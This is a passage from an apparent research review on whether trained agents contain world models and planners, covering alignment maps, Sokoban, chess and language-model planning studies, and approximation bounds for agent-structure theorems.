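Li and colleagues use a similar idea to supplement their definition of a world model, which requires only that a simple decoder g can read the model off the internals z. Let f₂ be the layers that turn z into the network's output. The world model is *causally complete* if there is a function φ₂ such that

φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z),

so that the output depends on the internals only through the model. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, but think it possible for networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition.

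A weaker condition concerns only some aspect of the output. If h picks out that aspect, the condition is φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)), and the aspect has to vary between inputs. For example, when researchers fixed the neuron that tracked a reviewer's mood at zero while the network was writing, human judges found the text negative, and when the neuron was fixed at one, they found it positive. The neuron affects the mood of the text without determining the next character. In the four rooms, B's first stored bit satisfies the weaker condition for the wing. Swapping it always sends the robot to the predicted wing, though half the time to the wrong room within it.

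These equations need a specified range of values for z. If z covers only the internals that occur in ordinary runs, C's store is a complete causal world model, because it always agrees with the lamps and so always determines the route. The equation fails only when a tester makes the store disagree with the lamps. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing with activations that the network does not normally produce. They also allow a world model to be *local*, meaning it works only for some states of the world, and suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones.

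Kori and Russo use "causal world model" in a different sense, to mean a model of objects, the relations between them and the effects of actions, which an agent can use to predict what happens when it intervenes in the world. A courier might have such a model of bridges and queues without anyone knowing which neurons encode it. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter intervenes on the agent itself.

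### How free may the alignment map be?

The map should arguably be allowed to undo an XOR, because otherwise B would fail although it works almost exactly like A. But if the map is unrestricted, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues guarantees a match with any algorithm for the task under four conditions. Different inputs must stay different in every layer, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. For each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

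The problem arises because a swap usually creates a combination of values that no ordinary run produces. The inverse of φ must map this combination to some pattern of activations, and if φ is unrestricted, we can choose it so that this pattern produces the predicted answer. There are enough spare patterns to do this because activations are continuous and inputs are countable. φ then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, much as an unrestricted function f did for the bare log.

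C's store still fails whatever map the tester uses, because nothing reads the store and so no value written into it changes the route. Even with an unrestricted map, an intervention test detects when part of a policy has no effect on its output, which a decoder can't do.

Sutter and colleagues tested how flexible a map has to be in practice, using reversible neural networks of different sizes as maps. On the puzzle about two pairs of objects, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network than in the earlier layers. This seemed to show where the network held the results of its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the evidence for that location disappeared. The most flexible maps were still more than 80% accurate on an untrained network.

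The gift-sentence experiment used language models from Pythia, a family saved at many stages of training. The algorithm for finding the recipient had one internal variable, whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of all sizes. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm to this model almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps did so only at the end, and their accuracy followed the model's accuracy on the task.

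One reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, accuracy was low, although the maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names. A map that has to cover new names can't rely on memorized pairings. This test guards well against the most flexible maps, but the tester has to decide which differences make an input new. A map that fails on new names may also still describe correctly what the network does with familiar ones.

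Another reply is to allow only linear maps, since their accuracy rises as the model learns. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on its own task, so even these maps may have learned some of the task themselves. Allowing only linear maps would also rule out B, because no linear map recovers X₂ from what B stores.

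Work on recovering world models from data offers a more principled way to decide which alignment maps to allow. Kori and Russo (2026) specify which changes to each part of a model preserve its meaning, such as reordering the objects in a scene or applying an invertible affine map to a hidden state. Alignment maps could be limited to the same changes, which would give a reason for the restriction but still exclude B's XOR. The remaining option is to report accuracy for a series of increasingly flexible maps, alongside the accuracy of the same maps on an untrained network. This describes the evidence fairly but doesn't give a yes-or-no answer.

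### Several explanations for one network

Even with strict rules for mapping networks to algorithms, a network may match more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list its every part and every way of assigning neurons to logic gates.

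They tried two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that reproduced those layers' output.

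Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they see little reason to reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron. Applying causal abstraction more strictly might help, because an explanation would then have to account for the components it leaves out. Accuracy on swaps doesn't require this. One could also accept several explanations, provided each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics.

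The conjecture about agent structure needs only one good alignment, so the explanation doesn't have to be unique. If the tester's map may apply an XOR, A and B each match both an algorithm that stores X₁ and X₂ and one that stores X₁ and X₁ XOR X₂. The policy represents the room under both explanations. Non-uniqueness matters when a rival explanation isn't an agent. D matches the idealized robot in every column of the table, but it matches a four-row table just as well. A definition could therefore require the idealized agent to fit better than every rival without a model or planner, but it would have to specify the rivals.

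One finding by Méloux and colleagues favours the conjecture. When they trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly with five or six. A network that must do many things has less spare capacity, so fewer algorithms fit it. Theorems about world models assume success on many goals, which may narrow the possibilities in the same way. But two-input logic gates are much simpler than the courier's town, and the multi-task networks still had many explanations.

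### Does the test presuppose the model?

*General agents contain world models* raises a different objection. Researchers conclude that a network has a world model when they alter a representation inside it and the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues reply that this consistency amounts to assuming that the agent does well under interventions. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Assuming the consistency is therefore close to assuming the model, and the argument risks being circular.

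The causal model in the 2024 theorem contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a red flag goes up whenever the bridge shuts. You can't tell from the probabilities whether the keeper shuts the bridge because the flag is up or someone raises the flag because the bridge is shut. The courier can reach all her goals without knowing, as long as nobody interferes. But if a child raises the flag as a prank, the courier needs to know whether the flag causes the bridge to shut.

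The charge is weak as a criticism of experiments, because experimenters measure whether a policy responds correctly to a swap instead of assuming that it will. A policy can fail this test, as C does with a score of 25% on its store. When Nanda and colleagues altered the board inside the Othello network, its predictions followed the altered board, but they might not have. Adapting to a changed environment also doesn't guarantee the consistency that an interchange intervention tests. If the goal moves to another room, the lamps change and C's robot follows them, but C doesn't react if someone rewrites its store.

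The charge of circularity is stronger against a theorem if one of its premises says that the policy acts well after any change to its supposed beliefs, because that premise already contains most of the conclusion. The way testers find alignment maps is also somewhat circular. They usually adjust the map until the swapped runs produce the predicted outputs, then cite the agreement as evidence. Testing on new inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the tester still chose the idealized agent and the class of maps.

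A theorem could avoid the circle by showing that ordinary success implies that the policy matches an idealized agent under interventions. But a bound on regret alone cannot limit ε for an alignment fixed in advance, because C's robot reaches the goal every time and still scores 25% on the store. If the alignment may be chosen afterwards using any map, Sutter and colleagues' result makes the theorem's conclusion nearly empty.

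## What would count as containing a planner?

An observer can check a candidate world model against the world, for example by comparing a candidate for the courier's map with the town and counting the mistakes. A planner is a process, so nothing in the town corresponds to it. The observer can check whether the courier's routes are good, but good routes can also come from habit or from a box of cards. A definition of a planner must therefore say which processes count, and researchers disagree about how many to include.

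### Goals in, plans out

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth describes a planner, or "search process", as something that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The rest of the system affects the search only through the goal, and the search affects the rest only through the plan. The goal and the plan together form a *Markov blanket*, so given both, the inner workings of the search provide no further information about the rest of the system. Wentworth allows random leaks, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a brain, as long as they carry no information. How large a leak a theorem could tolerate is a separate problem.

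The search must also be able to query the world model, and this description leaves that channel vague. It also counts some odd things as planners, such as a directory that lists a complete route for every address. The directory takes in a goal, returns a plan and has no other contact with the courier's mind. Only the requirement to handle a broad range of goals counts against it. The directory needs a new entry for every address, starting point and street closure, so a cap on its length would eventually exclude it.

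*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives a narrower definition. Altair's planning module identifies candidate actions and predicts their outcomes with the world model, and the agent's values then select one. Wentworth warns against equating search with "brute-force search", which means listing actions and evaluating their consequences. A courier who has three exits at each of 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion possible routes and does not compare them all. She may instead trace a route backwards from the address, or first decide which bridge to use and then fill in the rest. A definition that requires a list of rival candidates would exclude a courier who constructs a single good route in this way.

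At the other extreme, a planner could be defined as any computation that outputs good actions. Every successful policy would then contain one, including policy D with its four-row table, and the conjecture about agent structure would be trivial.

### Stored values

Suppose the courier has a table with a number for each junction, measuring how good it is to be there when the parcel is for the mill. At each junction she moves to the neighbour with the highest number. She compares options, as Altair requires, but looks only one step ahead. Whoever worked out the numbers did the rest of the planning. The table also serves only one goal, so it fails Wentworth's condition.

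A *successor representation* can handle many goals. It stores how often the courier can expect to visit each place after a given choice, with later visits counting for less. Suppose a left turn at the church leads to the bakery and then the mill, a right turn leads to the school and then the bank, and each stop counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. She stores 1 for the bakery and 0.9 for the mill under "left", and 1 for the school and 0.9 for the bank under "right". For a parcel to the mill, "left" scores 0.9 and "right" scores 0, so she turns left. She can choose a turn for a new address immediately, without imagining any journey.

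Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, places the successor representation between cached values and explicit simulation, since it supports flexible choices without simulating each path at the moment of decision. But it adapts poorly when the streets change. Suppose the council closes the street from the bakery to the mill and opens one from the school to the mill. A planner with a map corrects two entries and finds the new route. A courier using the successor representation still goes left until she has updated its predictions. The successor representation counts as a planner if a planner is anything that turns many goals into good actions, but not if a planner must also cope with a corrected world model.

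### Flint's policy without a stored model

A policy that does something very like planning may not have a separable planner. The agent described earlier, which draws world models at random and discards them, comes from Alex Flint's reply to Wentworth. Flint starts with any agent that models the world and then plans, and supposes that it does both by gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small adjustments. A different agent can then reach the same plan with the two steps mixed together.

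For example, suppose the courier must choose where to wait for a boat that will land at kilometre 0, 4 or 10 along the river bank. Her loss is the square of her distance from the landing place. Given her observations, the probabilities of the three places are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An agent with separate parts would work out these probabilities and then choose the spot with the lowest expected loss, which is kilometre 3.5.

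Flint's agent can start with any plan, such as kilometre 5. It draws a landing place at random, scores it against the observations and moves its plan a little towards it, in proportion to the score. If each move is a tenth of the distance times the score, drawing kilometre 0 shifts the plan to 4.75, and drawing kilometre 10 shifts it to 5.125. The plan drifts towards 3.5 and settles there if the steps gradually shrink. Between rounds, the agent stores only its observations and its current plan. The probabilities can't be worked out from 3.5 alone, because many other combinations give the same number.

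One reader objected that the agent still has to do some modelling to score the draws, and that it stores its current best plan separately. Both points are right, so the example is stronger evidence against a separate world model than against a separate planner.

Flint suggests that the most efficient version of such an agent must separate modelling from planning, which is plausible when there are many goals. If the courier makes 50 plans from the same evidence, with 1,000 rounds per plan and ten draws per round, Flint's agent scores possible worlds 500,000 times. An agent that stores its beliefs scores each of the three possible worlds once and reuses the results. This advantage is less certain when there are too many possible worlds to list.

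Flint's example of a robot factory supports the same idea. A central computer deploys simple robots each day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and makes more like them. If this system has a world model or a planner, it is spread over the computer, the robots and their surroundings. Engineers could instead train a predictor of how each design would perform and search for designs with good predictions. The predictor is a clear world model and the search is a clear planner, and both exist only because they save time. However, Flint suspected that this was only one of several architectures, and no one in the discussion offered a proof.

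### Four tests that admit degrees

Experiments can't wait for an agreed definition, but they can measure several things that we would expect of a planner:

- **Goal swap.** If someone alters the goal that the policy represents, how often does its behaviour change to suit the new goal?
- **Thinking time.** How much better do its plans become if it computes for longer before acting?
- **Early plan.** How well can a decoder read its future moves from its internals before it makes them?
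- **Plan swap.** If someone alters the moves it represents, how often does it make the altered ones?

The early-plan test is weak on its own. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could predict the model's outputs far in advance, even though producing them requires no plan.

In the four-room example, policy D fails only the thinking-time test. Its row number passes the other three tests, whether we regard it as a goal or a plan, but D gains nothing from more time because it has nothing left to compute. Policy A may not gain either, because finding a route to one of four rooms is easy. The tests therefore work best on hard tasks with too many situations to list in a table.

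### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is such a task. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, with no built-in world model or planner. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and act on them.

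They fitted linear decoders to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as a possible value for each. These did far better than decoders given only the board. The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, the decoded plans predicted its later actions steadily better. The network's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time emerged during training together with these representations.

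For the plan swap, they built 200 puzzles with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's internals to represent the short route as one the player would never take and the long route as its next direction. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of the same size. The corresponding test with boxes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes. The evidence that the network evaluates plans was weaker, since it consisted of examples in which a plan ran into an obstacle and then changed.

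Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a second network of the same design and explained much of how it does this. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each with one number per square. They identified 59 *path channels*. In most of these, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers changed the path channels to make the network take a different move of their choosing, it did so 88% of the time.

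The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets by copying a high number from one square to the next. Walls contribute negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections through which competing directions suppress each other. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle after training only on 10 × 10 boards, which a network relying on a stored list of routes could not do.

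These weights encode where a push takes a box, which is part of a transition model, and they also carry out the search. Like Flint's agent, the network therefore mixes modelling with planning, though the network's model is permanent. This is mild evidence against the idea that efficiency requires modelling and planning to be separate, at least when there is only one kind of goal. The network's values also differ slightly from its training reward. Training penalized every step, but the path channels do not record plan length. The network tends to take the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target.

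### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). On its own, the network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

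The researchers studied the third move in a sequence, which the player makes after the opponent's reply to its first move. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. When the researchers replaced the activations on the square where the third move would land with those from a slightly altered position, the odds of the correct first move fell sharply. The average effect in one layer would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The same replacement on the most important of the other squares would reduce it to about 37%. A decoder predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

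This plan swap is only partial, since it shows that damaging the represented move spoils the network's choice, but not that the network will carry out a different plan. Jenner and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

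The planner doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since a decoder could read the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and damaging the relevant activations still lowered the odds of the correct move. But 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

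A definition of "planner" based on behaviour would miss such a case, and one that requires the plan to determine the action would reject it. The case also complicates the thinking-time test, because the network generally plays better when it uses more of its layers, but in these puzzles the last layers made its choice worse.

### Words that a language model has not yet written

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Several studies have tested how well decoders can predict later tokens from a model's activations. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that decoders became less accurate over the next eight tokens of a model's written reasoning. They could predict further ahead only in tasks with regular solutions, such as computing parity. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found a similar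 decline in Llama and Qwen models on a random generation task. Prediction improved as the models produced more output. This may be partly because regular output, such as a list of even numbers, is predictable whether or not the model plans it.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured mutual information between compressed summaries of the activations instead of using decoders. They found that the planning horizon depended on the task, and that models kept information about correct continuations they did not use. They made no interventions, so their evidence passes only the early-plan test. The information about unused paths may come from the prompt, which in a maze task can describe every path.

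Sion tried to rule out such explanations. In the main test, a decoder had to identify paths that a language model had not chosen. It was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice. A later design compared pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice but a different unchosen path continued. Accuracy was 52.1%, not reliably better than chance (50%). Sion concludes only that this method found no representations of alternatives, and does not claim that the model has none.

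Rhyming couplets allow stronger tests, because the rhyme at the end of the second line is a goal that the words before it can prepare for. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and others. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. The evidence was a few examples from one closed model.

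Hanna and Ameisen turn this pattern into a definition. A model plans if it represents a future word, and this representation causes it to write both that word later and a context that suits it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", and must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made the models that had succeeded worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them helped models that had failed. The effect also appeared when the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, so the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as a single unit.

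The results on couplets were mostly negative. Changing the rhyme represented at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme were hardly better suited to it. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of the second line and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, the model was as likely to produce that rhyme from the original line as from the one written after the change. The models seemed to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line, except in some short phrases such as "in the night".

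By contrast, Maar and colleagues conclude that hidden planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They changed the represented rhyme in 23 open models, and the new rhyme appeared about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in the models that rhymed worst. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models complete what remained. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line already led towards it.

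The two studies disagree partly because of where they made their changes. Maar and colleagues chose the position and layer with the largest effect, which could be the last word of the first line. Changing that word's representation would alter the rhyme even if the model looked back at the word only when it needed a rhyme. A plan formed before the second line should also be usable at the line break.

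Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the largest model of each family, a decoder could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in 67% of cases. The other 13 models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, did so in 0% to 7%. Replacing the activations at the rhyme word itself worked in most of them. In Gemma, five attention heads, which carry information between positions, accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break. The sample was small, with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions each, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Most of these models can apparently rhyme without planning the rhyme at the line break, even though a decoder finds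 it there.

All the open models in these studies are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, their negative results may not hold for larger models.

| Study | Goal swap | Thinking time | Early plan | Plan swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | untested | passes | passes | passes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | untested | passes in earlier work | passes | passes |
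| Jenner and colleagues, chess | untested | untested | passes | partly |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | partly, for concern about safety | mixed | passes | partly |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, language | untested | untested | passes | untested |
| Sion, language | untested | untested | fails for unchosen paths | untested |
| Hanna and Ameisen, language | passes for "a" and "an", partly for couplets | untested | passes | untested |
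| Maar and colleagues, language | passes | untested | untested | untested |
| Ma and Rui, language | at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B passes | untested | passes in larger models | untested |

The strongest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, where the goal is always to put boxes on targets. The network handles a broad range of goals, as Wentworth requires, if each arrangement of targets counts as a different goal; otherwise it plans for only one. The main experiments changed the network's routes but not its represented targets, so they don't show whether the same search would work for a goal inserted from outside. The language-model studies do swap goals, but only among rhymes and single words, and their evidence of planning is the weakest.

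## Why has approximation kept blocking a theorem?

A theorem about real systems has to allow for error both in the behaviour it assumes, because no animal or trained network is optimal, and in the structure it derives, because none has the tidy parts of an idealized agent. Wentworth's theorem about minimal memories and the result that an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits about its environment both assume exact optimality. When researchers loosen such premises, the conclusions weaken and sometimes become vacuous. This happens for several reasons, some easier to deal with than others.

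### Good behaviour without an agent's structure

Suppose the north bridge is open on 98 mornings out of 100. One courier has no map and always rides to the north bridge, so she delivers on 98% of days. Another plans every route on a map, but one delivery in ten fails because the map shows a street that no longer exists. A courier with an accurate map could deliver every parcel, so the first courier's regret is 0.02 and the second's is 0.10. If we keep only policies with regret below 0.05, we discard the courier who plans and keep the one who follows a fixed habit.

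Lower regret therefore doesn't always mean more structure. Altair's cap on length does not solve this. It excludes lookup tables because they are long, but a habit is shorter than a planner. No single habit works across a more varied class of environments, but a large policy can store thousands of habits and can also combine them with planning. A courier who follows habits on 95 days out of 100 and plans on the other five may be optimal on all 100.

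Li and colleagues think that many neural networks may be mixtures of this kind, and they let context determine how good an approximation must be. That is reasonable for an experimenter, who can report how much of the behaviour the world model explains, but a theorem requires a threshold fixed in advance.

One could try to prove a theorem about the performance that habits alone can't reach. Let δ₀ be the lowest regret that any policy without a world model or planner can reach within the length cap. A policy with regret below δ₀ must then contain at least part of a world model or planner. This resembles the target for better-than-average policies in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. But working out δ₀ requires a definition of "without a world model or planner", and researchers disagree about that definition. δ₀ also falls as the cap rises, since longer policies can hold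 more habits.

A policy may also be a perfect agent with a slightly different goal. Altair points out that a policy that scores well on one utility function may be trying to increase a similar one. If the firm wants parcels to arrive on time and the courier wants to finish early, the same route serves both goals on most days. Compared with an ideal agent that has the firm's goal, she looks like a rough approximation, even though she plans perfectly for her own goal.

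### Errors that accumulate

The lamp policy that counts presses up to 1,000 shows how much a small error can matter. Only one step in 1,001 is wrong, but after that step the count no longer matches the lamp. The mismatch lasts for the next 1,001 presses, until the same wrong step corrects it. In the long run, the policy's record of the lamp is wrong half the time.

We can describe this more generally with the square from the exact definition, in which U updates the memory, V updates the model and f maps one to the other. Suppose that f(U(m, s)) is always within ε of V(f(m), s), and that V multiplies the distance between two model states by at most k. If the two start in agreement, then after H steps they differ by at most

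ε(1 + k + k² + … + kᴴ⁻¹).

Suppose each step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by k. With k = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε. With k = 1, it is Hε after H steps, and with k = 1.1 it reaches about 138,000ε after 100 steps. Observations usually make k smaller, because they help correct a mistaken model. For example, a policy that tracks a lamp's state across button presses could correct its record if it saw the lamp every hundred presses. A theorem about approximate models of the present state therefore needs an assumption about how often observations reveal that state, or about how fast errors grow.

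If each step in a transition model has two possible next states and the model's probabilities are off by at most ε, then its probability for any event over H steps is off by at most Hε. Suppose the courier has a 0.001 chance of a puncture at each junction, a puncture ends the trip, and her model gives punctures probability zero. The model predicts that she will certainly get through 100 junctions, but her actual chance is about 90.5%. The prediction is off by about 9.5 percentage points, close to the limit of 10.

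Keeping the error within 0.1 over 100 steps therefore seems to require ε = 0.001. The theorems about recovering a transition model from a policy's choices give the goal depth needed to guarantee that accuracy. The table lists the depths for δ = 0.1 and a transition with probability 0.5, except that the bound for the simpler goals has to hold for every transition probability.

| Bound | Goal depth needed for ε = 0.001 |
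|---|---|
| Random policies | about 817,000 |
| Deterministic policies, main bound | about 556,000 |
| Deterministic policies, goals with only two sequences | roughly 200,000 |
| Deterministic policies, estimate for small δ | about 10,600 |

The main bound and the estimate for small δ come from *General agents contain world models*, and the other two from Cifuentes. The estimate for small δ is

δ√(πP(1 − P)/(8n)) + (½ + √(2π))/n,

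where n is the number of tries, or about half the depth. The gap between 556,000 and 10,600 comes entirely from the proofs, since the policy and the goals are the same in both cases.

A depth of 556,000 makes the premise very hard to meet. If irreparable mistakes occurred independently at each sub-goal, a policy could average no more than about one per 5.3 million sub-goals and still keep δ at 0.1.

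The figure of 556,000 is also much too pessimistic, because it combines two worst cases that don't occur together. The main bound allows the largest errors for transitions with a probability near 0.5, but such errors add up slowly. If a model takes a fair coin to land heads with probability 0.501, then over 100 tosses it gives no event a probability that is wrong by more than about 0.008, far below Hε = 0.1. Errors add up fastest for rare events such as punctures, where the main bound is much tighter. If we measure each step's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and apply a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, P cancels, and the error over H steps is at most about

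√( H(j − 1) / (2(n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where j is the number of possible next states and n is now the goal depth. This approximation requires the error in each probability to be small compared with the probability itself. For an error of 0.1 over 100 steps, it gives a depth of about 5,600 with two possible next states and 106,000 with twenty. Much of this difficulty is therefore a matter of loose bounds, and better proofs could reduce it.

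Better proofs would help less when the premise is average regret. Nayebi's bound on the transition model includes the term δ̄/c(γ), which does not shrink as the goals get deeper. With γ = 0.25, splitting an allowed error of 0.001 equally between the two main terms requires an average regret of about 0.0003 and about 12 million tries.

Nayebi's method for recovering how observations follow one another can fail more abruptly, because it has to invert a matrix of estimated probabilities. If the estimates are too rough, the matrix may have no inverse, and the theorem gives no conclusion. Its sufficient condition is

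d√( (1 + |A||O|)ε ) ≤ 1/(2‖S⁻¹‖),

where d is the number of basic tests, |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations, S is the true matrix and ε is the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities. Suppose there are ten tests, five actions and ten observations, and that each of ten histories makes a different test certain and the others impossible, so that ‖S⁻¹‖ = 1. Then ε may be at most about 0.00005. Since ε is at least twice the average regret, the regret may be at most about one in 40,000.

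### Leaks between modules

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth allows information to leak through a planner's boundary as long as the amount is approximately zero. But a leak that carries very little information on average can still have a large effect.

Suppose that at one junction in 1,000 someone whistles from the left or the right, each equally often, and the courier turns towards the sound whatever her plan says. At each junction the leak has three possible values, "no whistle", "left" and "right", with probabilities 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005. Their entropy is about 0.012 bits, which is the most information the leak can carry per junction. Yet a whistle decides at least one turn on 2% of trips that pass 20 junctions, and on 63% of trips that pass 1,000.

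A leak can also be small but affect every turn. If something outside the planner makes the courier choose one of two equally good turns with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, it supplies 0.007 bits per junction, which is less than the whistle's limit.

Pinsker's inequality implies that a leak of I bits changes the probabilities of the planner's outputs by at most about √(0.35 × I) on average. For a leak of 0.012 bits, this bound is about 0.065. To guarantee a change of at most 0.001, the leak must be below about 0.000003 bits per step. Because of the square root, making the bound ten times smaller requires a leak a hundred times smaller.

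Small leaks matter most when they occur in the situations that test a policy. Suppose the bridge is shut one day in 1,000, and a friend whistles to send the courier to the detour only on those days. She never fails, and the leak carries very little information on average, but her planner may contain no information about closures. Under a theorem that allowed leaks up to some average number of bits, a success that came from the friend could be attributed to the planner.

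A limit on bits can also be too strict. If the courier's planner registers the colour of every passing car but this never affects its plans, several bits cross the boundary harmlessly at each junction. We could instead measure a leak's effect by replacing the leaked information and checking whether the plan changes. The colours of the cars would then score 0. The whistle would score 1 in the worst case and about 0.001 per junction on average, and "approximately zero" doesn't specify whether to use the worst case or the average.

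### Limits that depend on the path

One way to avoid choosing a tolerance is to let the error go to zero. Altair hopes for a function ϵ(t, δ, n) such that every policy of length at most n, whose performance by time t is within δ of the ideal, satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ϵ(t, δ, n).

Here δ is the shortfall in whatever performance measure the theorem uses. The constant ϵ = 1 satisfies this for any policies at all, so the function also has to shrink. Altair would like it to do so whatever the length cap:

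for every n, ϵ(t, δ, n) → 0 as t → ∞ and δ → 0 together.

(The post prints δ → ∞, but this must be a slip, because δ is a shortfall.) Altair uses the shortfall because raising the required performance while t stays fixed eventually rules out every policy. There are only 2ᵗ possible sequences of binary actions by time t, so a policy can have reached only finitely many levels of performance. Once the requirement exceeds them all, the claim that every remaining policy is an agent is vacuously true.

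The joint limit causes a separate problem, because more time can let a simple heuristic pass the filter. Suppose a courier without a map delivers to the same address every day and finds the way by trial and error. She is late 50 times and then never again. If we measure performance by the share of parcels that arrive on time, her shortfall after t deliveries is 50/t, so she passes whenever tδ is at least 50. With δ = 0.01, she fails after 1,000 deliveries and passes after 5,000. Altair instead expects agents to pull ahead of simple heuristics as time passes. That is right if the address changes every day, because she then keeps being late.

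A simple function that behaves in this way is

ϵ(t, δ) = tδ/(1 + tδ).

Its value depends on how fast δ falls as t grows.

| Time t | δ fixed at 0.01 | δ = 1/t | δ = 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |

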